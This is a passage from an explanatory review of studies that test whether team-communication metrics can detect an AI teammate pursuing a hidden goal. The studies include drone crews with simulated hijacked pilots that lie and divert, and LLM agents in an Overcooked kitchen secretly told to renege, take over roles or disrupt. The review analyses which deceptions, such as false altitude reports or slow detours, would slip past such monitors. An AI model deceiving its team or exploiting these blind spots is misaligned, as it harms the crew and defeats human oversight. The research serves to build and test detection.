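The expert's crews did best on every measure of performance. The experimenters also introduced obstacles during the mission, called "roadblocks", such as a new target. The expert's crews had odds of overcoming a roadblock about four times those of the novice crews and seven times those of the crews with the synthetic pilot. The novice crews and the synthetic pilot's crews did not differ reliably on roadblocks or mission score, but the synthetic pilot's crews were slower and less accurate at individual targets.

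Two experimenters independently rated the crews' teamwork. Their ratings followed the same order as the mission results, with the first two groups level and the expert's crews well ahead. Agreement between the two raters was only fair (weighted kappa 0.36). They agreed more when sorting messages into types (0.77), which suggests that classifying messages is easier than rating teamwork.

According to Cooke and colleagues, crews with the synthetic pilot did more pulling (asking for information) than pushing (sending it without being asked). Their published counts do not show this directly, since these crews sent more status updates than questions about status, and fewer of both than the novice crews. The description fits the trend over time better, because all-human crews asked fewer questions as they gained experience, while crews with the synthetic pilot did not.

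Repeated requests from the navigator were also more common with the synthetic pilot, but they were rare in every group. If they occur independently, about half of the missions with the synthetic pilot would contain at least one, as would more than a third of the missions with a novice. A detector that flagged a pilot after a single repeated request would therefore hardly distinguish the synthetic pilot from a novice.

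### Too rigid, too loose

*Team coordination and effectiveness in human autonomy teaming* describes coordination as rigid in the crews with the synthetic pilot and unstable in the novice crews. The expert's crews performed best. Their coordination was metastable, which here means that they kept a recognizable pattern but could depart from it when they needed to.

The researchers turned this into a general model. *A conceptual model of team dynamical behaviors and performance in human-autonomy teaming* (2018) combines the drone work with a study of pairs of people who searched for victims in the video game Minecraft, and relates coordination to performance by an inverted U. A simple curve of this kind is

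performance = a − b(x − x₀)²

where x is the team's stability, x₀ is the best level of stability, a is the best performance, and b sets how fast performance falls on either side. A crew that is somewhat too rigid can have the same score as one that is somewhat too loose. If a study includes equal numbers of both, the ordinary correlation between stability and performance may be zero, even though the two are closely related.

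An earlier experiment suggests a straight-line relationship between stability and performance instead. *Team coordination dynamics* reports on all-human drone crews whose members returned for a second session, some with the same partners and some with new ones. More stable crews overcame more roadblocks. These crews may all have been on the loose side of the curve, where extra stability helps, or the two lines of research may have measured different kinds of stability. Contrary to what one might expect, the crews with new partners were more stable. Replacing a human member is therefore another event that can shift a metric without any misbehavior.

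The three-pilot experiment cannot show that moderate stability makes a crew perform well. The expert pilot knew the task and followed a script for sharing information, which would improve a crew's score regardless of how it affected the crew's stability. To isolate the effect of stability, researchers would have to compare crews with equally skilled pilots but different degrees of stability.

The DET values in the table don't give a threshold either. The example crew with the expert had a DET of 47 percent, which the researchers interpret as metastable. A control crew in the first experiment had 46 percent but belonged to the looser of that experiment's two groups. The novice pilot's crew in the second experiment had 34 percent, although both it and the control crew knew they were working with a human volunteer. Cooke and colleagues' report gives group averages for performance but no DET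 results for the second experiment, and three individual crews can't show how much the groups overlapped.

The synthetic pilot's limitations were enough to make its crews look abnormal. In the example crew with this pilot, DET was high partly because there were stretches when nobody wrote anything, such as between minutes 30 and 35. Such silences could occur because a pilot doesn't understand a message, has crashed, or is ignoring its teammates on purpose.

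Even a baseline from crews with the same AI pilot, or from a crew's own past, changes over time. Scores fell between the first and last missions in crews with the synthetic pilot and rose over the first four missions in crews with the expert, so crews were changing for ordinary reasons throughout the day. A modern language model has different weaknesses from the ACT-R program, and its developers may update it several times a year, so each version would need a new baseline.

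### Disturbances as they happen

Detecting sudden changes is easier in one respect, because a monitor can compare a team with its own recent pattern and doesn't need a standard for what a good team looks like.

Gorman, Hessler and colleagues tested this in the drone simulator in *Dynamical analysis in real time* (2012). During a mission, someone working with the researchers unexpectedly began demanding information from the crew. Their program estimated the largest Lyapunov exponent as messages came in, using several window sizes at once to reduce the risk of choosing a bad one. It detected the disturbance while it was happening, early enough for someone to step in.

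This was a demonstration on one three-person crew. It provides little evidence of the method's sensitivity, because a method that catches only half of all disturbances would have an even chance of catching this one. One crew is also too few for a useful estimate of the false positive rate. The disturbance was easier to detect than a pilot quietly changing course would be, because the confederate acted directly on the crew's communication.

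Neurosurgery teams provided a test outside aviation. *Demonstration of a Method for Real-time Detection of Anomalies in Team Communication*, from 2017, replayed recorded communication data as though they were arriving live. The program predicted each new value of DET from the team's earlier values and measured how far off it was, by the root mean square error:

RMSE = √[mean of (actual − predicted)²]

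If the program predicts a DET of 60 percent in each of two windows, and the actual values are 57 and 45 percent, the errors are 3 and 15 points. The RMSE is the square root of (9 + 225)/2, or about 10.8 points. Squaring gives the large error more weight than a simple average would, which suits the RMSE to detecting sudden breaks. The novelty measure for drone crews follows the same principle but predicts entropy instead of DET.

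The researchers knew when disturbances had occurred, looked at the errors at those points, and concluded that the method detected the disturbances accurately. They also examined how window size affected detection. Checking known disturbances tests sensitivity, but it does not show how often the errors were just as large during routine work. A surgical team has many ordinary reasons to change its pattern, such as moving to the next stage of the operation. The choice of error threshold for an alarm therefore depends on the routine periods as much as on the disturbances.

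In 2019, Gorman, Grimm and their co-authors analysed simulated emergencies with medical teams and submarine crews, and added a step to identify which members contributed to a change. *Coordination Restructuring in Team Training* (David, Hoogeboom and colleagues, 2026) summarises 2019 research by Gorman and others, in which teams responded to disturbances by changing who spoke after whom, and expert teams adapted faster than novices. Disturbances may therefore be harder to detect in expert teams. If a practised crew deals with a strange heading in 30 seconds, a two-minute window contains mostly normal messages. The volunteers in the drone experiments had trained for only an hour or two, so thresholds set on their data might not suit professionals. A professional crew might also adapt to a misaligned pilot so smoothly that the metrics barely change.

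### Critical events in convoy training

The most substantial early test of a communication alarm used what people said as well as the pattern of their exchanges. *DARCAAT* (Foltz, Rosenstein and colleagues, 2008) describes a system, built for the US military research agency DARPA, that analysed the speech of soldiers practising convoy operations. The researchers collected recordings of about 300 missions, most from a virtual training game at Fort Lewis and the rest from live exercises at the Army's National Training Center. They did most of their modelling on 72 of these missions.

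Speech recognition software turned the radio traffic into text, with about 34 errors for every 100 words, which the researchers considered good enough for their purpose. Other programs then used latent semantic analysis to measure features such as how closely a transcript resembled those of teams of known quality and how well each remark followed from the one before. They also measured word choice and patterns of interaction. The researchers used machine learning to select the combination of features that best reproduced the judgements of seven military experts.

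The experts had listened to the recordings and rated the teams on command and control, understanding of the situation, use of standard procedures, battle drills and overall teamwork. The system's ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.36 to 0.43 for individual events, which typically lasted one to five minutes, and at 0.71 to 0.83 for whole missions. Squaring these correlations shows that the two sets of ratings shared 13 to 18 percent of their variation for events and 50 to 69 percent for missions. The mission figures may be somewhat too high, because they use ratings from the two experts who agreed with each other most. Still, it makes sense that a longer record gives a better estimate, and an alarm has to work with short stretches, where the estimates were much weaker.

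The experts also marked "critical events", meaning anything that changed the scope of the battle or the commander's plan, or disrupted the pace of the operation. The system divided each recording into overlapping windows and flagged an event if it classified any of the event's windows as critical. On recordings not used for training, it detected 81 percent of critical events, with a false positive rate of 22 percent.

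Foltz and colleagues also report an area under the curve of 95.6 percent, which makes the system sound much more accurate. The curve shows how sensitivity rises as an operator accepts more false positives. The area under it is the chance that the system scores a randomly chosen critical case higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. This area is 100 percent for a perfect system and 50 percent for guessing.

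The two results barely fit together. Sensitivity cannot fall as an operator lowers the threshold. If it is 81 percent at a false positive rate of 22 percent, it can be at most 81 percent at any lower false positive rate and at most 100 percent at any higher one. The largest possible area is therefore

0.22 × 0.81 + 0.78 × 1 = 0.958

or 95.8 percent. To reach 95.6 percent, the system would have to catch nearly 81 percent of critical events with almost no false positives, and nearly all of them as soon as the false positive rate passed 22 percent. In that case, an operator would have no reason to accept 22 percent false positives for a sensitivity of 81 percent, since a slightly different threshold would be far better. Straight lines from the bottom left corner of the graph to the reported point, and from there to the top right corner, would enclose an area of only about 80 percent.

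The researchers may have calculated the area for single windows, and the sensitivity and false positive rate for whole events. Flagging an event whenever any of its windows looks critical makes false positives more likely. If a system wrongly flags 5 percent of ordinary windows, and an event consists of five independent windows, it wrongly flags 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent, of ordinary events. The convoy windows overlapped, so they were not independent, but the false positive rate would still be higher for events than for single windows. The sensitivity of 81 percent and the false positive rate of 22 percent are the safer figures to use, because they describe alarms that someone would have received.

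The experts identified critical events by listening to the same communication that the system analysed. The results therefore show that software can recover much of what an expert hears in a team's conversation. If something went wrong and nobody mentioned it, the experts would probably not have marked it, and the system's failure to detect it would not have counted as a miss. Those cases are especially relevant to detecting a teammate with a hidden goal.

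### Recent validation work

*Validating Measures of Team Reorganization and Interdependency in Response to Uncertainty* (2024) tested related metrics on data from a five-day experiment in which teams managed a simulated air battle. The metrics measured how the teams reorganized when something uncertain happened and how strongly the parts of the system depended on one another. Teams whose communication was more interdependent performed better, but most of the metrics' power to predict performance came from reorganization and interdependency in the technology the teams were using. This supports monitoring the controls and the aircraft along with the chat. Doing so would also be useful for catching a misaligned pilot, because its commands to the aircraft reflect its goal more directly than its teammates' questions do.

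Grimm and colleagues likewise found correlations between measures of resilience and team performance in two experiments with drone crews whose pilot could fail.

David and colleagues used moving-window entropy to study emergency medical teams before and after training. They divided each session into periods of orderly coordination (equilibrium) and periods of disorder (ataxia). Peaks in entropy marked the transitions. High-performing teams switched between the two more often than low-performing teams, but they also spent more time in equilibrium.

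These findings are compatible if good teams have many short periods of disorder. Suppose one team has eight disordered periods of one minute each and another has two of ten minutes each. The first team has more disordered periods but spends less time in them, 8 minutes against 20. An alarm that counted peaks in entropy would go off more often for the better team. Measuring how long disorder lasts might be more useful, but it would make the alarm slower.

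What people did during the disorder also mattered. Members of high-performing teams combined standard procedures with speaking up and checking on the situation, while members of low-performing teams took less initiative. To see this difference, David and colleagues had to record not only who was speaking but also whether each message concerned an action or a piece of information, and whether the speaker conveyed it explicitly or implicitly. They criticise earlier research on turn-taking, including Grimm and colleagues' work on resilience, for overlooking what team members communicate to each other. A record of only who sent each message and when might show the same peak for a team that is solving a problem as for one that is no longer working together.

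### Intent

The researchers in these studies wanted to train teams and help them adapt, not to find a team member with a goal of its own. *Prospects for Augmenting Team Interactions* places such measures within a wider effort to build systems that give teams of people and machines feedback as they work. For that purpose, a coach can use an alarm without knowing anyone's motives, because a crew that has become rigid may benefit from advice whether the cause is a confusing display, a tired navigator or a slow pilot.

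Showing that a metric detects intent would require a different experiment. Researchers would need to compare crews whose AI pilot secretly pursues another goal with crews whose pilot is loyal, and both kinds of pilot would have to fly and communicate equally well. Otherwise the metric might only detect a clumsy pilot, as it did with the ACT-R program. Some of the loyal pilots should make honest mistakes that take the drone to the wrong place, because a useful detector has to distinguish these from deliberate detours.

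The expert pilot in the second drone experiment worked for the experimenters and followed their script, and its crews had the best coordination of the three groups. The script happened to serve the crews' interests, but the metrics didn't measure whether it did. An AI pilot could follow the same rules for passing on information while serving some other goal, and the communication could look just as healthy as long as the pilot kept its crew well informed and on schedule.

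## What happened when the AI teammate failed or was hijacked?

Two experiments with drone crews come close to testing whether team metrics can reveal an AI pilot that works against its crew. In both, researchers made the pilot malfunction several times and then, in the last mission, simulated a hijacking in which it gave false information and flew toward enemy territory. Grimm and colleagues analysed both experiments to study how crews recover from trouble, not to build an alarm, but they calculated entropy and novelty throughout the missions, so their results show what happened to these metrics during the simulated hijackings.

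### The experiments

A trained experimenter in a separate room played the pilot, following a script that imitated the ACT-R pilot and its limited English. The navigator and the photographer sat in one room with a partition between them and believed the pilot was a computer program.

In the ten-mission experiment, 22 crews flew in two long sessions, one to two weeks apart. In the training experiment, 30 crews flew five missions in a single session, after one of three kinds of training. The first mission in each experiment had no failures. After that, crews faced the following problems:

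| Problem | What went wrong | What the crew had to do | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display failure | The pilot or the photographer lost information such as altitude, airspeed or distance to the target | Get the information from a teammate | Both |
| Agent failure: repeated question | The pilot kept asking for information it already had | Notice this and send the information again | Both |
| Agent failure: early departure | The pilot left before the photographer could take a good picture | Tell it to go back | Both |
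| Agent failure: misunderstanding | The pilot misread the required altitude or airspeed | Repeat the right values until it complied | Both |
| Communication cut | The photographer's messages stopped reaching the pilot | Relay them through the navigator | Training only |
| Power loss | The crew's screens went dark one after another | Share information before the next screen failed | Training only |
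| Hijacking | The pilot gave false information and flew toward an enemy waypoint | Report it to intelligence | Both |

The training experiment also combined a display failure with an early departure. Display and agent failures lasted five to seven minutes. In the ten-mission experiment, every mission after the first had one of each.

### Nine crews out of 22

The hijacking came during the last mission, in the final 10 minutes according to Grimm and colleagues, or the final 20 according to *Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming* (Lematta, 2019). To overcome it, the navigator or photographer had to send a chat message to "intelligence", a role played by another experimenter, saying that the drone was off its route and heading for an enemy area.

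*Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2019) reports that in the ten-mission experiment, the pilot denied that the enemy waypoint was its destination, which made the attack harder to recognise. But during training, the experimenters had warned the navigators about this waypoint and told them to alert intelligence if the drone moved toward it.

Even so, only 41 percent of the crews (nine out of 22) overcame the hijacking, compared with 65 percent for display failures and 64 percent for agent failures. With so few crews, the data are compatible with a true rate for hijacking anywhere from about 23 to 61 percent. Grimm and colleagues don't give a corresponding figure for the training experiment.

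The three percentages also measure different things. Overcoming an ordinary failure meant getting a good photograph of the affected target, while overcoming the hijacking meant reporting it. A crew whose navigator noticed the strange heading and argued with the pilot for ten minutes without reporting the hijacking would have failed by this standard, so more than nine crews may have noticed that something was wrong.

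Some crews may have mistaken the hijacked pilot's deviation from the plan for another ordinary failure. By then, each crew in the ten-mission experiment had seen nine non-malicious agent failures, and in at least three of them the pilot had flown off too early. The last mission was also busier than the others. Experience with a faulty pilot did not make crews better at dealing with it. As the missions went on, they overcame more display failures but fewer agent failures.

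People who work with an unreliable AI teammate get used to explaining away its behavior. A hijacker or a misaligned agent can benefit from that, which is a problem for any detection method that depends on human reactions.

### Entropy during failures

Grimm and colleagues expected entropy to rise during failures, because a crew facing an unfamiliar problem has to do a wider variety of things. In the ten-mission experiment, average entropy was lowest in routine flight, higher during display failures and highest during agent failures. All three differences were statistically significant.

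The researchers expressed the size of the effect as partial eta squared, which can be calculated from the test statistic F and its degrees of freedom:

partial η² = (F × df₁) / (F × df₁ + df₂) = (49.45 × 1.78) / (49.45 × 1.78 + 1237.56) = 0.066

F compares the differences between the three conditions with the background variation. The degrees of freedom, df₁ and df₂, reflect the number of conditions and the number of observations. A value of 0.066 means that the type of situation accounted for 6.6 percent of the variation in entropy, after setting aside stable differences between the records and the effects of crew quality. In the training experiment, the figure was 5.1 percent. Psychologists often study effects of this size, but they are small for an alarm, because most of the variation in entropy was unrelated to whether there was a failure.

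The result is also not specific to communication, because Grimm and colleagues pooled entropy values from the communication, vehicle and controls layers and from the system as a whole. Average entropy could have risen because the drone kept changing course, even if the crew's messages followed their usual pattern.

Pooling also makes the result look more certain than it is. Judging by the degrees of freedom, the analysis treated about 700 combinations of crew, mission and layer as separate subjects. But these came from at most 22 crews, and one crew with an unusually strong reaction to failures could appear up to 36 times (nine missions in four layers).

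Some of the rise in entropy probably came from the script rather than from the humans. A pilot that keeps repeating a question adds its own messages to the record, and one that leaves a target and has to return adds changes of heading. A misaligned agent need not do either, so its entropy could stay closer to normal.

Entropy rose by about the same amount in high-, medium- and low-performing crews. This is useful for monitoring because the metric also responded in crews that handled failures poorly, but an operator can't tell from the size of the rise which crews need help.

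These figures from the ten-mission experiment exclude the hijacking. Each crew experienced it only once, so Grimm and colleagues left it out of their statistical tests, as did *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams*. The evidence on entropy during a hijacking therefore comes from the training experiment, where the last mission included both the hijacking and the power loss.

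Entropy in that mission did not differ significantly between the power loss and the hijacking. However, only 29 crews had usable data, which may be too few to reveal a moderate difference. The power loss also always came first, so crews were more tired, or more practised, when the hijacking began. Still, the result does not support the idea that entropy can distinguish a hijacking from a power loss.

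Ordinary agent failures produced the highest entropy, probably because they took more work to solve. A crew had to keep sending the AI pilot the right altitude until it complied, but could deal with the hijacking by sending a single message to intelligence. An alarm based on entropy alone could therefore react more strongly to a pilot that misunderstands its instructions than to one under enemy control.

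### Which layers changed

Grimm and colleagues also used their three relaxation times to measure how soon each layer changed after a failure began. The table lists the significant correlations between these times and the crews' results in the hijacking. A negative correlation means crews whose patterns changed sooner did better.

| Layer | Metric | Result | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Entropy | Overcoming the hijacking | −0.36 to −0.38 |
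| Vehicle | Novelty | Overcoming the hijacking | −0.43 |
| Whole system | Entropy | Overcoming the hijacking | −0.38 to −0.40 |
| Whole system | Novelty | Overcoming the hijacking | −0.46 to −0.47 |
| Vehicle | Entropy | Mission score | −0.44 to −0.53 |
| Vehicle | Novelty | Target processing efficiency | −0.41 to −0.43 |
| Communication | Novelty | Recovery score | 0.51 to 0.52 |

The timing of these changes shared 13 to 22 percent of its variation with success in overcoming the hijacking, based on the squared correlations. Those correlations all come from the vehicle or the system as a whole. The communication layer, which matters most for monitoring a team's messages, had no significant correlation with whether a crew overcame the attack.

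One reason may be that the decisive message was missing from the record. The communication layer has nine sensors, exactly the number needed for three crew members who can each write to either teammate or to both. If the researchers defined them this way, the sensors would have missed any message to intelligence, even though a crew succeeded by sending one.

Communication was related to a different result, the recovery score, which is a crew's efficiency on the next target minus its efficiency on the target affected by the hijacking. One crew scored 974 on the affected target and 980 on the next, for a recovery score of 6. Another fell to 458 and then rose to 853, for a recovery score of 395. Crews whose communication took longer to become novel tended to have higher recovery scores, and crews with high scores had usually done badly during the attack. This suggests that crews that were early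 to change how they communicated were better able to keep working. This interpretation is uncertain because a crew that did badly on both targets would also have a score near zero.

When the display and agent failed together, crews whose communication entropy changed sooner were more likely to succeed (correlations of −0.37 to −0.43). Crews had to negotiate with the pilot to solve that problem, which probably explains why the chat record was more informative there.

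The correlations for the vehicle may partly reflect the rules of the experiment. In the ten-mission experiment, a report to intelligence ended the mission. If the same rule applied in the training experiment, an early report would have cut the record short, so any peak in entropy would have had to come early. A short relaxation time could then result from the crew's report rather than predict it.

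Some of these correlations may also be due to chance. For each type of failure, Grimm and colleagues had two metrics, four measures of performance, four layers and three relaxation times, which makes 96 possible correlations. With a significance threshold of 0.05, about five would pass by chance if there were no real relationships. For the hijacking, 17 passed, more than chance would usually produce if the tests were independent. But the three relaxation times for a given layer tend to rise and fall together, so the 17 results amount to only seven distinct findings.

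The Bonferroni correction, a standard adjustment for running many tests, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 96 tests the threshold would be about 0.0005, and the smallest p-value for the hijacking was 0.002, so none of those results would pass. Grimm and colleagues did not apply the correction because it would have raised their chance of missing real effects. They concentrated on medium and large correlations instead. That is a reasonable way to look for leads, but a second experiment would have to confirm them before anyone relied on them in a detector.

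### The effect of training

The training experiment in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) gives another reason for caution. Its three groups received different training. One group flew its practice mission with a pilot that sent and requested information early, to encourage the humans to do the same. The experimenters told another group that the pilot was "imperfect" and still under development. That group's pilot responded slowly during practice, and the experimenters encouraged the crew to be persistent. The third group had standard training.

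The crews with coordination training sent more information relative to the amount they requested, photographed targets faster and overcame more agent failures. *Training and Verbal Communications in Human Autonomy Teaming* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2020) found that all three groups requested information equally often, and less often as time went on. A monitoring program would therefore detect a difference in how much information crews sent, even between healthy crews that differed only in their training.

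Training may also change what a metric means. Grimm and colleagues looked at relaxation times for communication during display failures. Among crews with coordination training, those whose communication entropy changed later had better mission scores (correlations of 0.56 to 0.64). Among crews that had learned to expect an imperfect pilot, those whose communication entropy changed sooner were more efficient at the affected target (correlations of −0.52 to −0.54). The comparison is rough because it uses two different measures of performance and only ten crews per group. But if the difference is real, an operator would need to know how a crew had trained before deciding whether a quick change in communication was a good sign.

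### What the crews wrote

Researchers also counted how often crews in the ten-mission experiment pushed and pulled information. They divided the crews into high, medium and low performers based on their mission scores, their efficiency at targets and the number of failures they overcame. These are the average rates per minute:

| | Routine flight | Display failure | Agent failure |
|---|---|---|---|
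| Pushing, high performers | 1.18 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| Pushing, medium performers | 1.12 | 1.43 | 1.57 |
| Pushing, low performers | 0.94 | 1.42 | 1.50 |
| Pulling, high performers | 0.81 | 1.22 | 1.63 |
| Pulling, medium performers | 0.68 | 1.04 | 1.26 |
| Pulling, low performers | 0.85 | 1.35 | 1.39 |

Questions and volunteered information both became more frequent under pressure, although the researchers had expected good crews to ask fewer questions and volunteer more information. High performers volunteered more information during display failures than in routine flight, and more still during agent failures. Low performers also volunteered more during failures, but about as much in one kind as in the other.

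During a seven-minute agent failure, a high-performing crew would push information about 14 times, compared with 8 times in seven minutes of routine flight. A low-performing crew would do so about 10 or 11 times during the failure and 7 times in routine flight. So a failure differs from routine flight by only about six messages in a high-performing crew and four in a low-performing one.

A single threshold for all crews would work poorly because high performers pushed slightly more during a display failure (1.59 per minute) than low performers did during an agent failure (1.50). Comparing each crew with its own past would help, but pushing became more frequent over the missions and dipped after the break between sessions, so a baseline from the first day would be wrong on the second.

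The pushing and pulling rates include the pilot's messages, and some of the increase comes from the script, because in one of the agent failures the pilot repeatedly asked for the same thing. The link between pushing and good performance is also partly a result of the study's design, because crews had to share extra information to overcome most failures and were grouped partly by how many they overcame. The groups did not differ reliably in total messages, so the type of message was more informative than the volume.

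This analysis compared routine flight with display failures and agent failures, but did not give separate rates for the hijacking. Lematta provides some indirect evidence by counting unique messages, those whose content or combination of sender and recipient was new for the crew. The count excluded routine messages about targets to reduce noise.

Crews sent an average of 42.8 unique messages in the first mission. The average fell to 26.1 in the eighth mission, then rose to 32.2 in the ninth and 44.7 in the tenth, when the hijacking took place. The hijacking may have contributed to the last increase, but the tenth mission also had a heavier workload and two other failures, and the count covers all 40 minutes. The first mission had nearly as many unique messages without any failures, because the crews were still learning how to work together. A program that monitored only unusual messages could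 therefore confuse a new crew with one whose pilot had been hijacked.

### Two crews in the last mission

An overview of the drone experiments gives DET values for two crews in the tenth mission. One crew overcame the display failure, the agent failure and the hijacking, and had a DET of 48 percent. The other overcame only the display failure and had a DET of 54 percent.

The overview calls the successful crew's communication "more rigid" than the other crew's, but this wording is probably a slip. The overview reports a higher DET, meaning more repetition, for the unsuccessful crew. That fits its conclusion that crews with more flexible behavior overcame more failures.

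But a gap of six percentage points between two crews is weak evidence either way, because crews with no hijacked pilot differ by more than that. In the earlier experiment with different kinds of pilot, for example, the published values ranged from 34 to 52 percent. The 48 and 54 percent values also cover a whole mission, so they combine the hijacking with two other failures and long periods of routine flight.

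The description of the crews' behavior is more useful. Members of the successful crew wrote more often during every failure. In the other crew, the navigator sent no messages during the agent failure. During the hijacking, that crew's photographer either failed to anticipate what the others needed or did not know anything was wrong.

The second crew's silence may partly explain its higher DET, since shared silence counts as repetition. If so, a detector that flagged a sudden loss of order would have missed this crew. A detector that flagged unusual silence might have caught it, but would also flag a crew that had nothing to discuss.

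### Trust in the pilot

If people trust an AI teammate less after it has been hijacked, they may write to it differently, and a metric might detect the change. In the ten-mission experiment, McNeese and colleagues measured trust with a 25-item questionnaire that participants completed after the fourth and tenth missions. Average trust in the pilot fell from 4.09 to 3.54 on a five-point scale.

The hijacking may have contributed to this fall, but the experiment can't show how much. Between the two questionnaires, each crew also went through six display failures and six agent failures. Questionnaires just before and just after the hijacking would have separated its effect from that of the failures. The researchers also didn't measure trust before the first failures, so it may already have dropped by the fourth mission.

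The paper describes its scale in two opposite ways, with 1 as "strongly agree" in one place and "strongly disagree" in another. McNeese and colleagues interpret the results as a loss of trust, which fits a scale where 1 means "strongly disagree". Their other findings support this interpretation. For instance, members of high-performing crews enjoyed working with the pilot less by the end.

Participants were more suspicious of the pilot than of each other. They agreed more strongly that they wanted a good way to keep an eye on it (4.18, compared with 3.30 for their human teammate). They were also less willing to give it the benefit of the doubt if someone questioned its motives (3.21, compared with 3.76). Yet most crews did not report the hijacking, so general distrust evidently wasn't enough to make them recognise an attack or tell someone about it.

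Questionnaires are too slow to serve as an alarm, so researchers have looked in team messages for signs of trust. Bhatti's (2021) thesis, *Exploring the Relationship between Anticipatory Pushing of Information and Teammate Trust*, measured how often people give a teammate information before it is needed, which it calls pushing. It compared a routine session with one that included technical failures. Between the two humans, trust and pushing were both higher in the session with failures, and the two measures were related. However, a conference paper on the same question found that both decreased between humans and the AI.

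This contrast could help identify which member caused a disturbance. If the navigator and the photographer begin to help each other more and the pilot less, the change points toward the pilot, whereas a rise in the whole crew's entropy doesn't point to anyone. But people would have the same reason to turn away from an incompetent pilot as from a hostile one. The training experiment suggests that their expectations matter too. Crews that learned early that the pilot was imperfect reported steadier trust in it over time, which could give a hijacked pilot longer to operate before anyone became suspicious.

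### Hijackings that nobody reports

Grimm and colleagues hope that real-time versions of their metrics could help operators notice dangerous team behavior early. But they did not test the metrics as a detector, and they report no sensitivity or false positive rate. A test would have to run the detector on complete missions without giving it the failures' start times, then count the hijackings it flagged and the alarms it raised at other times.

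Such a test should also separate the crews that reported the hijacking from those that didn't. In the ten-mission experiment, nine crews told intelligence about it. An alarm would help these crews only if it came before their message. The other 13 crews needed an alarm, but the metrics may be least informative for them, because messages about a strange heading can raise communication entropy only if someone writes them. If the navigator believes the pilot's denial and the photographer is busy with the camera, the chat log may look like any other crew's.

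The remaining layers depend less on human suspicion. They would record the pilot's turn toward the enemy waypoint even if nobody mentioned it. But an honest misunderstanding can also cause an unexpected turn.

Suppose an alarm went off for all nine crews that reported the hijacking and for three of the 13 that didn't. Its sensitivity would be 55 percent (12 of 22), compared with 41 percent for the crews alone. But if the alarm came after the nine crews' own reports, it would help only the other three crews, and ten hijackings would still go unreported.

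## Does a hidden goal show in the messages?

The hijacked pilot in the drone experiments gave false information and flew toward an enemy waypoint. A misaligned teammate can also withhold useful information, break its promises, take over other members' jobs, or do its own job in a way that slows everyone down. Each of these should affect different metrics, and some may not affect any metric based only on senders, recipients and times.

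### Five kinds of divergence

The predictions in this table follow from how the metrics work, not from experiments with misaligned pilots.

| Divergence | Example in a drone crew | What should change | What may stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding | The pilot stops volunteering its airspeed | The pilot pushes less and its teammates pull more | DET, if the pilot still writes something every minute |
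| False content | The pilot reports the wrong altitude | The gap between messages and instruments | Every flow metric, and the pushing rate |
| Broken promises | The pilot agrees to a waypoint and flies to another | The gap between messages and controls | Every flow metric, until someone complains |
| Taking over roles | The pilot tells the photographer which target comes next | The kinds of message each member sends | Entropy, if the overall mix of channels is as varied as before |
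| Slowing the task | The pilot takes a slightly long route to every target | Time per target, and the mission score | Any metric calculated over a short window |

Flow metrics are best suited to detecting withheld information, because an unsent message leaves a gap in the record. But a pilot can withhold information without leaving a gap if it replies on time with an answer like "not sure". *Should I Trust You?* (2025), a study of lies in the negotiation game Diplomacy, sorts lies by keyword and classifies those containing "no idea" or "not sure" as withholding information.

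Detecting a broken promise requires comparing what an agent promised with what it did. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) does this for Cicero, an AI that plays Diplomacy, by translating messages into structured statements of the moves a player intends. It treats broken commitments and lies as distinct but overlapping. For example, a player may break a sincere promise of support after changing plans, or lie by blaming an earlier broken promise on a typing error. The translation can also be wrong. The detector in *Should I Trust You?* caught a player who offered support that never came, but it missed another player's lie because it had misread the message.

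Slowing the task is hard to detect because any two-minute window of the mission would look normal. Suppose a crew needs 200 seconds per target and would photograph 12 targets in 40 minutes. If the pilot adds 30 seconds to each target, the total falls to about 10. Detecting the slowdown would require knowing how many targets this crew should have photographed.

### A false altitude

Suppose the photographer needs an altitude above 3,000 feet and asks the pilot for it. The pilot stays at 2,500 feet but reports 3,100 at the usual time.

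A false report doesn't change DET, because the pilot sends it in the same minute as an honest pilot would. Entropy stays the same because the same channel is active for the same seconds, and so does novelty, which is calculated from the entropy curve. The pushing rate counts the false report as a push. Latent semantic analysis would place the true and false messages in nearly the same position, since they differ only in a number.

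In the drone simulator, all three members can see the altitude, so the photographer could catch this lie by checking. The lie would work best when the photographer's display has failed, as it did repeatedly in the experiments by Grimm and colleagues.

The lie can affect the flow of messages later if it spoils the picture. In the crew with a coordination score of about 1.7, information, negotiation and feedback came at minutes 10, 12 and 15. If the first picture fails and the photographer gets a good one only at minute 18, the score falls to (18 − 10)/(18 − 12), or about 1.3. Stalling the negotiation raises the score instead, so an alarm set for high scores would miss the lie.

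A program with access to the instruments would find the 600-foot gap at once, but it couldn't tell whether the pilot meant to mislead anyone. A loyal pilot descending at 600 feet per minute would make the same error if its reading were a minute old. Repeated errors that always spoiled pictures of the same site would be stronger evidence of a hidden goal, although a faulty altimeter could also produce errors that all go one way.

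### Four agents in a kitchen

In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) tested the last three kinds of divergence on teams made up only of AI agents. They adapted Overcooked, a video game about cooking under time pressure, for four players who share a chat channel. Player 1 fetches onions and Player 2 fetches tomatoes. Player 3 slices both and carries them to the pots, and Player 4 cooks and serves the soup. An episode lasts three minutes, with at most 250 actions, and the team's result is the number of soups it serves.

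All four agents used the same small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 mini. One copy of the model chose each agent's next action and another wrote its messages. An agent sent a message when a teammate addressed it or when a simple program detected a possible problem, such as an idle pot. The program didn't tell the agent what the problem was, so the agent had to work it out from the map, the chat and a record of everyone's actions.

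In three quarters of the episodes, Player 2 had secret instructions to misbehave in one of three ways:

- The Reneger agreed to do a job and then did a different one.
- The Misallocator did its own job but kept taking over its teammates' jobs as well.
- The Disruptor kept to its role and its word but left ingredients on out-of-the-way tables, so that its teammates had to walk further.

The researchers adjusted the instructions so that each type misbehaved in about 30 percent of the relevant steps. This makes the comparison fairer, because a type that broke the rules more often would have been easier to notice. The full experiment crossed four conditions (the three types and a healthy team) with three kitchen layouts and two levels of vigilance. The researchers ran 30 episodes of each combination, for a total of 720 episodes.

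These are the results at the lower level of vigilance, from 90 episodes per condition:

| | Healthy team | Reneger | Misallocator | Disruptor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soups served | 7.4 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| Actions before a teammate mentioned a problem | – | 47 | 42 | 77 |
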